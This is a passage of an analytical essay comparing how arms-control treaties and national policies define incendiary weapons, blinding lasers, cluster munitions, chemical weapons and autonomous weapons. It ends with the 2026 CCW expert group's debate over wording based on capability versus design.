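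The words "one of their combat functions" matter for multipurpose devices. Two such devices were close to sale in 1995. The manufacturer of the American Laser Countermeasure System, which was mounted on an M16 rifle, said its "primary objective" was to detect and jam enemy optical equipment. The system could also permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, and the US Army had not ruled out using it that way. The Chinese company Norinco was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" for use against sensors and eyes. Its sales leaflet listed injuring or "dizzy[ing]" the eyes of enemy soldiers as "one of its major applications".

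Under a "primarily designed" test, both makers could have argued that their main target was equipment. The adopted wording removes that defence if the designers also meant the device to blind people. Norinco's leaflet would have been strong evidence that they did, although the company could have claimed that "dizzy" meant a temporary effect. The American rifle laser is a harder case because its fact sheet mentioned only equipment, and the ability to blind does not by itself bring a laser under Article 1. Lawyers never had to argue the point because the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme on 5 October 1995, the day delegates settled the text, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its device.

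The same review conference adopted "primarily designed" for anti-personnel mines seven months later, so the delegates had not rejected the word "primarily" in general. Armies held millions of mines and almost no blinding lasers, so strict wording on lasers required them to give up little. Doswald-Beck calls Protocol IV the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Nunn recommends the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons for that reason. But if states accepted the wording because they had little to lose, it will be harder to copy for weapons that armies already own.

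### Range-finders, dazzlers and anti-drone lasers

Article 3 exempts blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military employment of laser systems". The exemption mainly covers range-finders, which use a laser pulse to measure the distance to a target and can injure anyone looking towards them. US Navy lawyers had already concluded that such secondary injuries were lawful, according to the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*. During the negotiations Britain warned that an unqualified rule would force it to restrict ordinary lasers, because soldiers might face war crimes charges, and that this would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the potential victims of blinding.

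As a compromise, Article 2 of the laser protocol requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when using any laser system, including those outside the ban. An army that buys range-finders must therefore train its soldiers to use them safely, and some armies were already introducing models that do not harm the eye. Protocol III imposes no such duty for munitions that its Article 1 excludes, such as smoke shells.

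Doswald-Beck argues that blinding by a laser used against optical equipment is not always "incidental", even though the text mentions this use. If a soldier aims a laser at an electronic sight, the beam damages a sensor, and an injury to a bystander is incidental. If the soldier aims at a pair of binoculars, the beam passes through the glass and blinds the person holding them, which is a direct effect.

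This reading still leaves a gap, because Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A manufacturer could claim that a laser was designed solely for use against people looking through magnifying optics, such as binoculars. The laser would also blind soldiers without binoculars at shorter range, but the manufacturer could call that effect incidental.

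Dazzlers, lasers that briefly overwhelm a person's vision, fall outside the ban because it concerns permanent blindness. The US military treats them as lawful after legal review and as a way to avoid lethal force, according to SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook Laser Dazzling*. However, Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a closer one. A dazzler, like a phosphorus smoke shell, can therefore do more harm than its maker intends. But soldiers can reduce the danger of a dazzler by keeping their distance, whereas phosphorus cannot make smoke without burning.

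The best argument for defining blinding lasers by purpose is that a ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered anti-drone lasers, which hardly existed in 1995. A beam that can burn through a drone can also destroy an eye. South Korea began deploying a 20-kilowatt laser against drones in December 2024, and Israel has since sent a version of its 100-kilowatt Iron Beam to the United Arab Emirates, according to Laser Wars' *The Global Laser Weapon Wave*. In the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025), the former Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby considers it most unlikely that the makers of such lasers designed them to blind people. On that view, Article 1 does not apply to these lasers, though users must still take precautions.

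Delegates put one number into the protocol. Article 4 requires the loss of sight to be irreversible and seriously disabling, and equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a person with normal sight sees at 200 feet. An eye specialist told them that visual acuity was the wrong test because it measures blurring, whereas lasers destroy parts of the retina. They kept it because it was the only internationally recognised scale and some delegations wanted a figure for establishing violations.

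### Cluster munitions

The negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty relied much more heavily on numbers. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers any conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". Although this definition includes the word "designed", it describes what the munition physically does. A government cannot avoid it by saying that the weapon's purpose is to destroy tanks, and an engineer can check whether a munition meets it by opening the casing.

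The convention then excludes several kinds of munition, some of them by purpose, such as those designed to dispense smoke or flares and those designed exclusively for air defence. The most contested exclusion exempts a munition from the ban only if it has all five technical features that the convention requires "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

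Governments argued over this list in Dublin on 26 May 2008. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) records that Austria and Morocco wanted a definition based on effects, in Austria's case because nobody knew what future weapons would do. Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary, and Venezuela said there was no evidence that meeting every criterion would prevent a munition from being indiscriminate. Many states wanted to delete the exclusion.

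Britain answered that precise criteria would prevent each government from judging its own weapons. Norway proposed the minimum weight, and the ICRC supported it as a way to "future-proof" the treaty by stopping states from getting around the limit on numbers. Austria's objection was sound, but anyone with a sample can count and weigh submunitions, while an effects-based exclusion would have let an owner argue that its own were reliable and accurate.

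### Testing the criteria on sensor-fuzed munitions

The criteria allow sensor-fuzed munitions, whose submunitions search for vehicles as they fall. The 155 BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell, releases two of them above the target area. Each spins as it descends on small wings, scanning the ground with infrared sensors and, in the newer version, a laser that measures the shape of objects. Software compares the readings with a target profile and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. If it finds a match, the submunition fires a metal slug down at the vehicle's thin top armour; otherwise, it destroys itself.

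Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, assessed this shell and four other munitions against the convention. The table shows the results for BONUS, for an American bomb, and for a Russian bomb and a Russian rocket that carry the same submunitions.

| Requirement for exclusion | BONUS shell | CBU-105 bomb | RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb | 9M55K1 rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
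| Fewer than ten submunitions | 2 | 40, fails | 15, fails | 5 |
| More than 4 kg each | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg, fails | 17.3 kg | 17.3 kg |
| Detects and engages a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Banned? | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the submunitions deactivate |

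The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* also says that the treaty does not prohibit BONUS, and reports that the US Army ordered 1,250 of the shells for $71 million in 2018. The American CBU-105 does not meet the treaty's number and weight criteria for exemption, although its submunitions have the same safety features. The Russian example is stranger, because the treaty bans a submunition when a bomb carries fifteen of them but probably allows it when a rocket carries five.

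Critics whom Jenzen-Jones cites consider the limits on number and weight arbitrary, because neither can be shown to prevent area effects or reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. They are right that the electronic features do more to make each submunition safe, but the number of submunitions does affect how many a single munition leaves unexploded. If one submunition in a hundred failed completely, a CBU-105 would leave an average of 0.4 unexploded submunitions and a BONUS shell 0.02. The limit is weak because it applies to each munition rather than each attack. An army that fires twenty BONUS shells releases forty submunitions, as many as one CBU-105, and should expect the same number of failures.

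The technical features also do not guarantee good performance. An American airman who directed CBU-105 strikes in Iraq in 2003 reported a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones says evidence from actual use contradicts this. The American SADARM shell has all five features and falls outside the ban, yet one of its submunitions was found unexploded in Iraq the same year. Designers can also make weapons that only just meet the thresholds. The CBU-105 carries its submunitions in canisters of four, and if each submunition weighed slightly over four kilograms, an army could lawfully drop a single canister by itself.

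Canada's legislation keeps the treaty's five criteria for excluding a munition but omits its phrase about avoiding indiscriminate effects. Under the treaty, a lawyer might argue that a munition that meets all five criteria should still count as a cluster munition if it harms a wide area. The Canadian version leaves little basis for that argument, which makes the exclusion easier to apply but also lets a dangerous weapon qualify more easily.

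Physical criteria also leave gaps when a weapon causes harm in a different way. The convention defines an explosive submunition as one that works by "detonating an explosive charge", so it does not cover the incendiary Grad rocket, which ejects about 180 burning elements. Jenzen-Jones found that the simplest thermite submunitions in Russian bombs only burn and are therefore outside the treaty, while two later variants are covered because they contain a small bursting charge. The phosphorus smoke shell is also outside the treaty because its felt wedges do not explode and munitions designed to dispense smoke are exempt.

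The most important criterion for autonomous weapons is the ability to detect and engage a single target object. Under this criterion, a munition's ability to find its own target is a reason to permit it, because the alternative is to saturate the area with explosives. That judgement depends on how well the sensors work, and many existing models have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

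### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention begins with an even wider category. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm". Because this definition depends on what a chemical can do, it covers a newly invented poison as soon as somebody makes it. The treaty lists specific chemicals only to guide verification.

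Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on toxicity. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

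A town that keeps chlorine to purify its water has a permitted purpose under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the amount it stores should be roughly proportional to the amount of water it treats. If a militia seizes the tanks and plans to release the gas over a village, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon even before the militia releases it. The treaty's definition depends on the present holder's intent, not the manufacturer's, so each new holder needs its own permitted purpose.

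Intention is normally hard to prove, and a holder can lie about it, but the condition on types and quantities gives outsiders something to measure. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent can plausibly say that it is testing gas masks, but one with a hundred tonnes cannot. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for declarations and inspections, which the CCW does not. In the laser negotiations, several states resisted a ban on production because it would have needed verification. An intention test borrowed from chemical weapons law would be much weaker without inspectors to check the holder's account.

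A separate clause covers munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm through the toxicity of these chemicals. By itself, that clause would not cover improvised weapons, such as industrial chlorine cylinders pushed out of a helicopter. But the treaty counts chemicals and munitions as chemical weapons "together or separately", so the chlorine is a chemical weapon even though the cylinder's maker didn't design it for war.

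White phosphorus is probably a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention, since it can poison the organs of a person who absorbs it. Firing it for smoke is still a permitted purpose, because hiding troops is "not dependent on the use of the toxic properties of chemicals". Firing it to burn people also counts, less comfortably, as a permitted purpose under the Convention, because burning depends mainly on heat. Other law governs that use. Phosphorus would become a chemical weapon if soldiers pumped its smoke into a bunker to choke the people inside.

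This distinction matters for Fallujah because in 2004 the United States was a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention but not yet to Protocol III. The phosphorus was not a chemical weapon if the gunners relied on fire and fear to drive insurgents out of their trenches, but critics had a serious argument that it was one if the gunners relied on the smoke making the trenches unbearable to breathe in. The gunners' article described the phosphorus as a "psychological weapon", which favours the first account but doesn't rule out the second.

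Riot control agents such as tear gas are easier to classify. The treaty defines them as unlisted chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that soon disappear. Police may use them because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but Article I forbids using them as a method of warfare, so the same canister is lawful against a violent crowd and unlawful against soldiers in a trench. The boundary can still be disputed, for instance when troops use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war, but it does not depend on the manufacturer's purpose. If an army loaded tear gas into long-range artillery shells, it would also be hard to show that the shells were meant for crowd control.

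### The smoke shell under borrowed wording

Effects wording can be as narrow as purpose wording. CCW Protocol I bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with undetectable fragments. Nunn praises this wording as precise and testable by engineers, but much of its precision comes from excluding weapons that cause such injuries only as a secondary effect. A grenade that wounds mainly with steel fragments falls outside the ban even if splinters from its plastic parts lodge in someone's body and surgeons cannot find them.

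The table shows how Protocol III would treat two weapons if states rewrote it by borrowing from each of these treaties. The first is an M825 shell that an army keeps only for smoke, and the second is a phosphorus grenade whose makers meant it both to screen troops and to burn people.

| Wording | M825 kept for smoke | Grenade for smoke and burning |
|---|---|---|
| "Primarily designed" to burn, as now | Outside | Disputed |
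| Designed to burn as "one of its combat functions" | Outside | Inside |
| Inside unless the holder intends a permitted purpose, such as smoke | Outside | Depends on the holder |
| Inside unless it meets technical limits on burning material | Inside, if the limits are strict | Inside, if the limits are strict |
| "Primary effect" is to burn | Probably outside | Disputed |

The laser wording is stronger than "primarily" because an owner cannot defend a weapon by citing a more important purpose. It would still not cover the M825 if its makers designed it only to produce smoke. The chemical weapons wording would cover that shell once a crew planned to burn people with it. It would also put the burden of explanation on the army, because a phosphorus munition would be covered until its holder showed a permitted purpose. Protocol III does not cover such a munition if nobody can establish its main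 purpose.

That change would not protect families living under a smokescreen if the permitted purposes included all smoke. Drafters could solve this by permitting phosphorus smoke only away from populated areas. The definition would still refer to the army's purpose, but a genuine intention to make smoke would no longer exempt a shell fired over a town.

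## American, British and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons

The United States and Britain first defined autonomous weapons for their own armed forces, while China wrote its definition for the CCW's expert group. All three governments already had weapons that use sensors to find targets, such as homing missiles and ships' defensive guns, and each definition accommodates them. The American definition does this by combining function and intention, while the British and Chinese definitions reserve the term for machines far more advanced than any in service.

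### "Can" and "is intended to"

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation without further input from an operator. This definition is based on function, so the maker's reasons for building a weapon don't matter. An engineer could test whether a weapon meets it by switching the weapon on near some targets and leaving it alone. A weapon that an operator watches and can override is still autonomous if it can fire without further orders.

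A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. That wording relies on intent without specifying whose. The two definitions also overlap, since a missile fits both if its software could choose its own targets but the army intends to fire it only at targets a soldier has picked.

The classification of homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch depends partly on tactics. Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous when fired at a tank the crew has located on an empty road, but an identical missile is used autonomously when a crew fires it towards the front line and lets it search for a target.

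The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was almost the same but referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version omits "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the omission changes little. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision did not radically change the policy and called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical concerns.

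### Review and exemptions

Under the directive, a weapon's classification determines whether senior officials must approve it, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some American military leaders think the country may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

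Among other things, these officials check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. They also check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

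A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also exempted supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. It likewise exempted autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The defensive exemptions now apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.

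A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is therefore autonomous but exempt. UNIDIR recommends this approach of defining a broad category first and then making exceptions, and it lets the Pentagon protect its defensive guns without denying that they are autonomous. However, the exemptions cover weapons "intended to be used" in the listed ways, so they too depend on intention, and a gun that can track a fast missile can probably also track a small boat with people in it.

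The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. The ICRC, however, counts mines as crude autonomous weapons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review has achieved. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The publication inferred that either no programme had met the conditions or officials had waived the review, as the deputy secretary of defense may do "in cases of urgent military need". The semi-autonomous category could also explain the lack of reviews, because a programme never reaches the reviewers if its managers record that an operator will choose the targets. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon was still reluctant to discuss the reviews nine months after the revision.

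### Intention inside one government

There is a good practical argument for using intention here. Many homing missiles could lock on to something their operator never chose, so a test based on capability alone might require some of the Pentagon's busiest officials to review most new guided missiles, leaving them less time for the weapons that raise new problems.

Intention is also easier to police within one organisation than between governments. Pentagon officials must document why a weapon is exempt, first before formal development and again before fielding. Field commanders need specific approval to modify the weapon or to use it in a way the exemption doesn't cover. Superiors can read the file and discipline an officer who breaks these rules. Protocol III gives foreign governments no access to such files. American drafters could therefore reasonably use "intended" in a directive and still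 reject it for a treaty.

But an army can install a capability now and change its intention later. Just Security points out that some weapons able to work fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. In a war that was going badly, an army might be able to drop that step with an order and a change of settings. The directive would require a new approval, but the deputy secretary could waive it. The drone would look the same to an outside observer.

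The term "specific target group" also causes difficulty. Under the directive, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" but not simply a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The brigade could argue that its operator selected every tank by selecting the formation. But the drones must still identify which tanks in the area belonged to it, which looks very much like selecting targets.

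### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, which was due by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American forces and their allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited the use of human judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that senators were also working on their own rules. It also describes the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms against using its models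 in fully autonomous weapons. If a contract borrowed the directive's categories, such a restriction might not cover a drone that the army fielded as semi-autonomous.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants a new definition for a different reason. It proposes to treat the whole chain of software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system. A command program might choose targets and send their coordinates to ordinary missiles. The missiles would not be autonomous, because each would strike only where the program directed it. The directive covers only "weapon systems", and the Pentagon could argue that a program on a headquarters computer is not one. A function-based definition can therefore miss software that selects targets if drafters apply it only to the weapons that strike them.

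### Britain and "higher-level intent"

Britain's Ministry of Defence set a much higher threshold in Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, its 2011 guidance on unmanned aircraft. It reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which could choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed pre-defined rules in response to its sensors was only "automated". The ministry predicted that people would describe increasingly complex systems as autonomous, and advised readers to call them automated unless they had human levels of situational understanding.

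Under the British definition, an autonomous machine would understand the purpose of its orders. If ordered to stop the enemy from crossing a river, it might decide to block a road instead of destroying the bridge. A drone that searched the riverbank for tanks and attacked every one it recognised would be automated under the British definition, even if nobody approved the attacks, but clearly autonomous under the American one.

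The ministry had sensible reasons for the distinction. Journalists and manufacturers often called remotely piloted aircraft autonomous, which made them sound more independent than they were. Predictability also matters in law, since a commander can more easily answer for a machine if its rules determine what it will do. The wording was also politically useful, because Britain could keep its ships' automatic defensive guns while assuring Parliament that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

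In 2017 new British doctrine repeated the definition and acknowledged that no such weapons existed or were likely in the near future. Critics objected that the government had therefore promised to forgo only weapons that nobody could build. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The committee thought this limited Britain's part in the international debate, and asked ministers to align the definition with the others by the end of the year. Ministers replied that they had no plans to change it.

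Britain later moved away from the high threshold but did not adopt another definition. In a 2022 policy statement, the government rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which resembles the American focus on what the machine does. In December 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had no working definition and urged it to adopt one. The government, which had argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks, declined. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the current British standard is "appropriate human oversight", which comes from a ministry publication of November 2024.

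The 2011 definition is good evidence for the government's doubts about defining terms early. The ministry can also apply a standard of oversight to all its AI systems without deciding which of them are autonomous weapons. But a promise not to own a type of weapon needs to specify which weapons it covers, because otherwise nobody can check whether the government has kept it.

### China's five features

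China's position paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The table gives each one and a way an army could avoid it.

| Characteristic | Meaning | How a weapon could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough force to kill | Use a payload too weak to kill |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Have a person approve one step |
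| No possibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Add an abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions, situation or target | Give it a target profile |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Fix the software before launch |

The paper said that the characteristics should "include but not be limited to" these five. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and that states might add more characteristics. The list could instead be read as warning signs, any one of which would be enough, but that reading makes little sense because every rifle would then count as an autonomous weapon on "lethality" alone.

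If a weapon must have all the characteristics to meet the definition, an army can avoid the definition by changing any one of them, and it would want to make most of these changes anyway. Commanders do not want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target, because it might attack their own troops. Even an old minefield would fall outside the definition because mines do not learn, although they kill without human control, their owner usually cannot switch them off remotely, and they explode under soldiers and farmers alike.

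The requirement of indiscriminate effect is also a problem because international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A ban limited to machines that kill regardless of the target would therefore add little to existing law. Later in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but made clear that its support did not extend to a ban on developing them.

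In a second paper, in 2022, China called autonomous weapons with the five features "unacceptable" and introduced a category of "acceptable" ones. These may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with humanitarian law and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. This was an improvement because it recognised that weapons outside the "unacceptable" category could still be autonomous and need conditions. The suspension requirement is in one respect stricter than the American directive, which permits some weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

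But many weapons could fall between the two categories. For example, a drone that attacks only radar transmitters and loses contact with its operator after launch is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it distinguishes radars from other objects and does not learn. The paper leaves open how such a weapon should be treated. Deciding whether a weapon is acceptable also requires judging whether it complies with humanitarian law, so lawyers would have to settle the hardest question before they knew which category applied.

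China explained this approach by saying that states needed to agree on technical characteristics before they could usefully discuss rules. It also considered "meaningful human control", a phrase many supporters of a treaty prefer, too general without clarification. That criticism is fair and applies equally to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". A less generous explanation is that the five features allow China to support a ban without giving up any weapon it has or is likely to want. The two explanations could both be true, and the papers do not show which mattered more.

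### When the threshold is too high

Protocol III's phrase "primarily designed" excludes phosphorus shells but does cover napalm and thermite, which armies have used extensively. The British definition requires human-like understanding and the Chinese one requires five extreme features together, so each may cover no existing weapon at all. A weapon can fall outside either definition even when everyone agrees about what it does, so its owner doesn't need to describe it favourably or hide any documents.

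A high threshold can be reasonable. States may accept a strict ban more readily before armies depend on the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. A narrow ban could work well alongside binding rules for autonomous weapons below the threshold. China's division into unacceptable and acceptable weapons might develop in that direction if states closed the gap between the two categories and made the conditions for acceptable weapons compulsory. Without those rules, a narrow ban would leave the weapons that armies are buying governed only by general law.

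Technical progress may lower the barrier, but it also reveals a weakness in the British wording. The 2011 note distinguished machines that follow rules from machines that understand, and much current target-recognition software fits neither description well. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its rules, and they cannot always predict how it will classify an unfamiliar object. It can lack both the predictability that made "automated" weapons reassuring and anything like human understanding.

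Planning software is even harder to classify. Just Security describes the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps and propose options to commanders. A program that turned a general's written aim into a list of strikes might seem to understand higher-level intent, but a government could argue that it only processed text. No test on a firing range would settle that disagreement, whereas engineers can check whether a drone can find and attack a tank without further orders.

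## The 2026 United Nations text: "capable of" instead of "designed to"

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a characterization of autonomous weapons based on what a system can do. It describes systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention. India, Israel and China had asked for wording based on design, and India mentioned Protocol III while making its case. The group's chair then put on record that a designer's purpose does not determine whether the text covers a system.

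Much of the evidence for how this happened comes from transcripts that the UN produces by speech recognition, which are unofficial and contain mistakes. For example, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which covers the afternoon of 31 August, sometimes has "little force" where delegates said "lethal force". The official record is the group's final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The characterization is in paragraph 25.

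### From December to September

The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered a combination of weapons and other components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under clause A, a system still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. Clause B included a system even if an army used it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. Clause C allowed for modifying the description later or excluding particular types of system.

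The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued a new version on 5 June 2026. Its opening, which Sari (2026) quotes in a University of Exeter working paper, still used "can". The main change was a second sentence in clause A, which excluded a system from the category if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined its specific target or group of targets. Norway had already agreed that a system must perform all three tasks to qualify, which it considered a big concession, and it later called the June version "a marked step back".

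The table shows how the two most disputed parts of the text changed.

| Version | What the system must do | Exclusion for targets chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | None |
| 5 June 2026 | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | People determine the specific target or group of targets |
| 31 August 2026, afternoon | Components "operate together to" identify, select and engage | People determine the specific target or specific group of targets, "and the moment of engagement" |
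| 4 September 2026 | "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging | People determine a "specific group of targets", as the chair explained the phrase |

### India's request for "designed to"

On the morning of 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript, India said that "designed to" would be more appropriate than "can", though this was not a red line. India acknowledged that "primarily designed to" in Protocol III had led to disagreement, but argued that "designed to" was a different phrase. It gave no other reason for preferring those words. More generally, India wanted a characterization that was not so narrow that it left loopholes, nor so broad that states lost sight of the main systems they wanted to regulate. It also feared that mentioning "technological components" could hamper civilian research, because such components have more peaceful uses than military ones.

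Israel, which had made the same request before, argued more fully that weapons law defines weapons by design because design reflects their intended use, and that wording states had already accepted in CCW protocols would be clearer and easier to implement. This argument has some force, since the treaties on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions all use the word "designed". But they use it differently. In the cluster munitions treaty it describes how a munition is built, while in the landmine ban governments still disagree about whether it refers to construction or purpose.

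India was right that "primarily" makes a difference, but the landmine negotiations suggest that removing it would not be enough, because an owner could still deny that a weapon's makers had the relevant purpose at all. Suppose a drone's software can find and attack vehicles unaided, but its manufacturer insists that it built the drone for operators who approve every shot. The manufacturer's account would be evidence that the drone falls outside a definition that uses "designed to", whereas a test flight would show whether the drone has the capability required by a definition that uses "can".

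Several governments opposed the change. Switzerland said it would shift attention from what a system can do to its "stated design purpose". Ireland said that "designed to" would create another loophole, and Mexico said that a reference to design would exclude a whole range of autonomous weapons. The transcript of Spain's reply is missing some words, but Spain seems to have had some sympathy for India's proposal while accepting that the chair's text had the most support.

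China wanted wording even closer to Protocol III, and that afternoon it proposed to cover a system only if it was "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that an autonomous device for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield should not count as a lethal autonomous weapon just because it might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. Protocol III exempts illuminants and signalling systems for a similar reason. However, a drone that only drops flares does not select and attack targets, so a function-based definition can exclude it without mentioning its purpose.

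In den Bosch replied by citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was also very effective against tanks. Norway objected that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". It added that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people, so a test of intent to kill would limit the category to anti-personnel systems.

The chair then nearly brought back the purpose test by accident, in a draft meant to settle a separate dispute. The draft referred to components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target", without the word "can". India welcomed the phrase as a compromise between "can" and "designed to". Ireland objected because a reader could take "operate together to" as a reference to the designers' intent. Russia, Britain, the United States and Pakistan also wanted "can" back, and by the end of the day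 the chair thought the group was very close to agreeing on it.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the group had worked on the understanding that whether paragraph 25 covers a system does not depend on its designers' purpose or its "primary function". He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. The reports of the 1980 conference contain no comparable explanation of "primarily designed".

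### Which system, and how capable

A test of capability has to specify what counts as the system. A drone may carry the explosive while a computer elsewhere chooses its target. Russia wanted the characterization to include targeting and command equipment in separate units. Israel wanted to limit it to a weapon's "integral" components, because weapons often rely on outside information and a loose definition could also cover the sources of that information.

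The June text used the phrase "functionally integrated", which the United States said did not work for it. The chair replaced this with components that "operate together", which most speakers found easier to accept. Pakistan accepted the new wording on the understanding that it includes components in separate units. It could cover the kind of headquarters software that CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat as a weapon system, if the software and the missiles together can complete an attack without a human choosing the targets. Australia, commenting on the earlier phrase, said it did not understand the text to cover software that only provides information to an autonomous weapon.

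Drafters can also make a definition too narrow by requiring a system to perform its tasks well. South Africa proposed the words "positively identify", hoping that requiring certainty would help with accountability. Norway agreed that autonomous weapons should be able to identify their targets positively, but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons that could not from the definition. Those weapons are more dangerous, so reliability is better treated as a condition for using a system than as part of its definition.

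### "Lethal force"

The group's mandate refers to "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, and both the United States and Russia wanted lethality in the main sentence of paragraph 25. The United States proposed limiting the definition to systems that engage their targets "with lethal force". Russia at first preferred "causing death to a person". It argued that the text would otherwise cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which it considered beyond the mandate. India, Israel and South Korea supported "lethal force", and India was willing to delete clause B if the group accepted the phrase.

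Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, since international humanitarian law does not define it. It wondered whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the characterization if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. It also thought the phrase contradicted clause B, under which non-lethal use does not exclude a system from the characterization. Russia also found the meaning unclear and suggested "lethal consequences" instead. That wording would have been worse because, as Norway had said of similar proposals, nobody could classify a weapon until someone had fired it.

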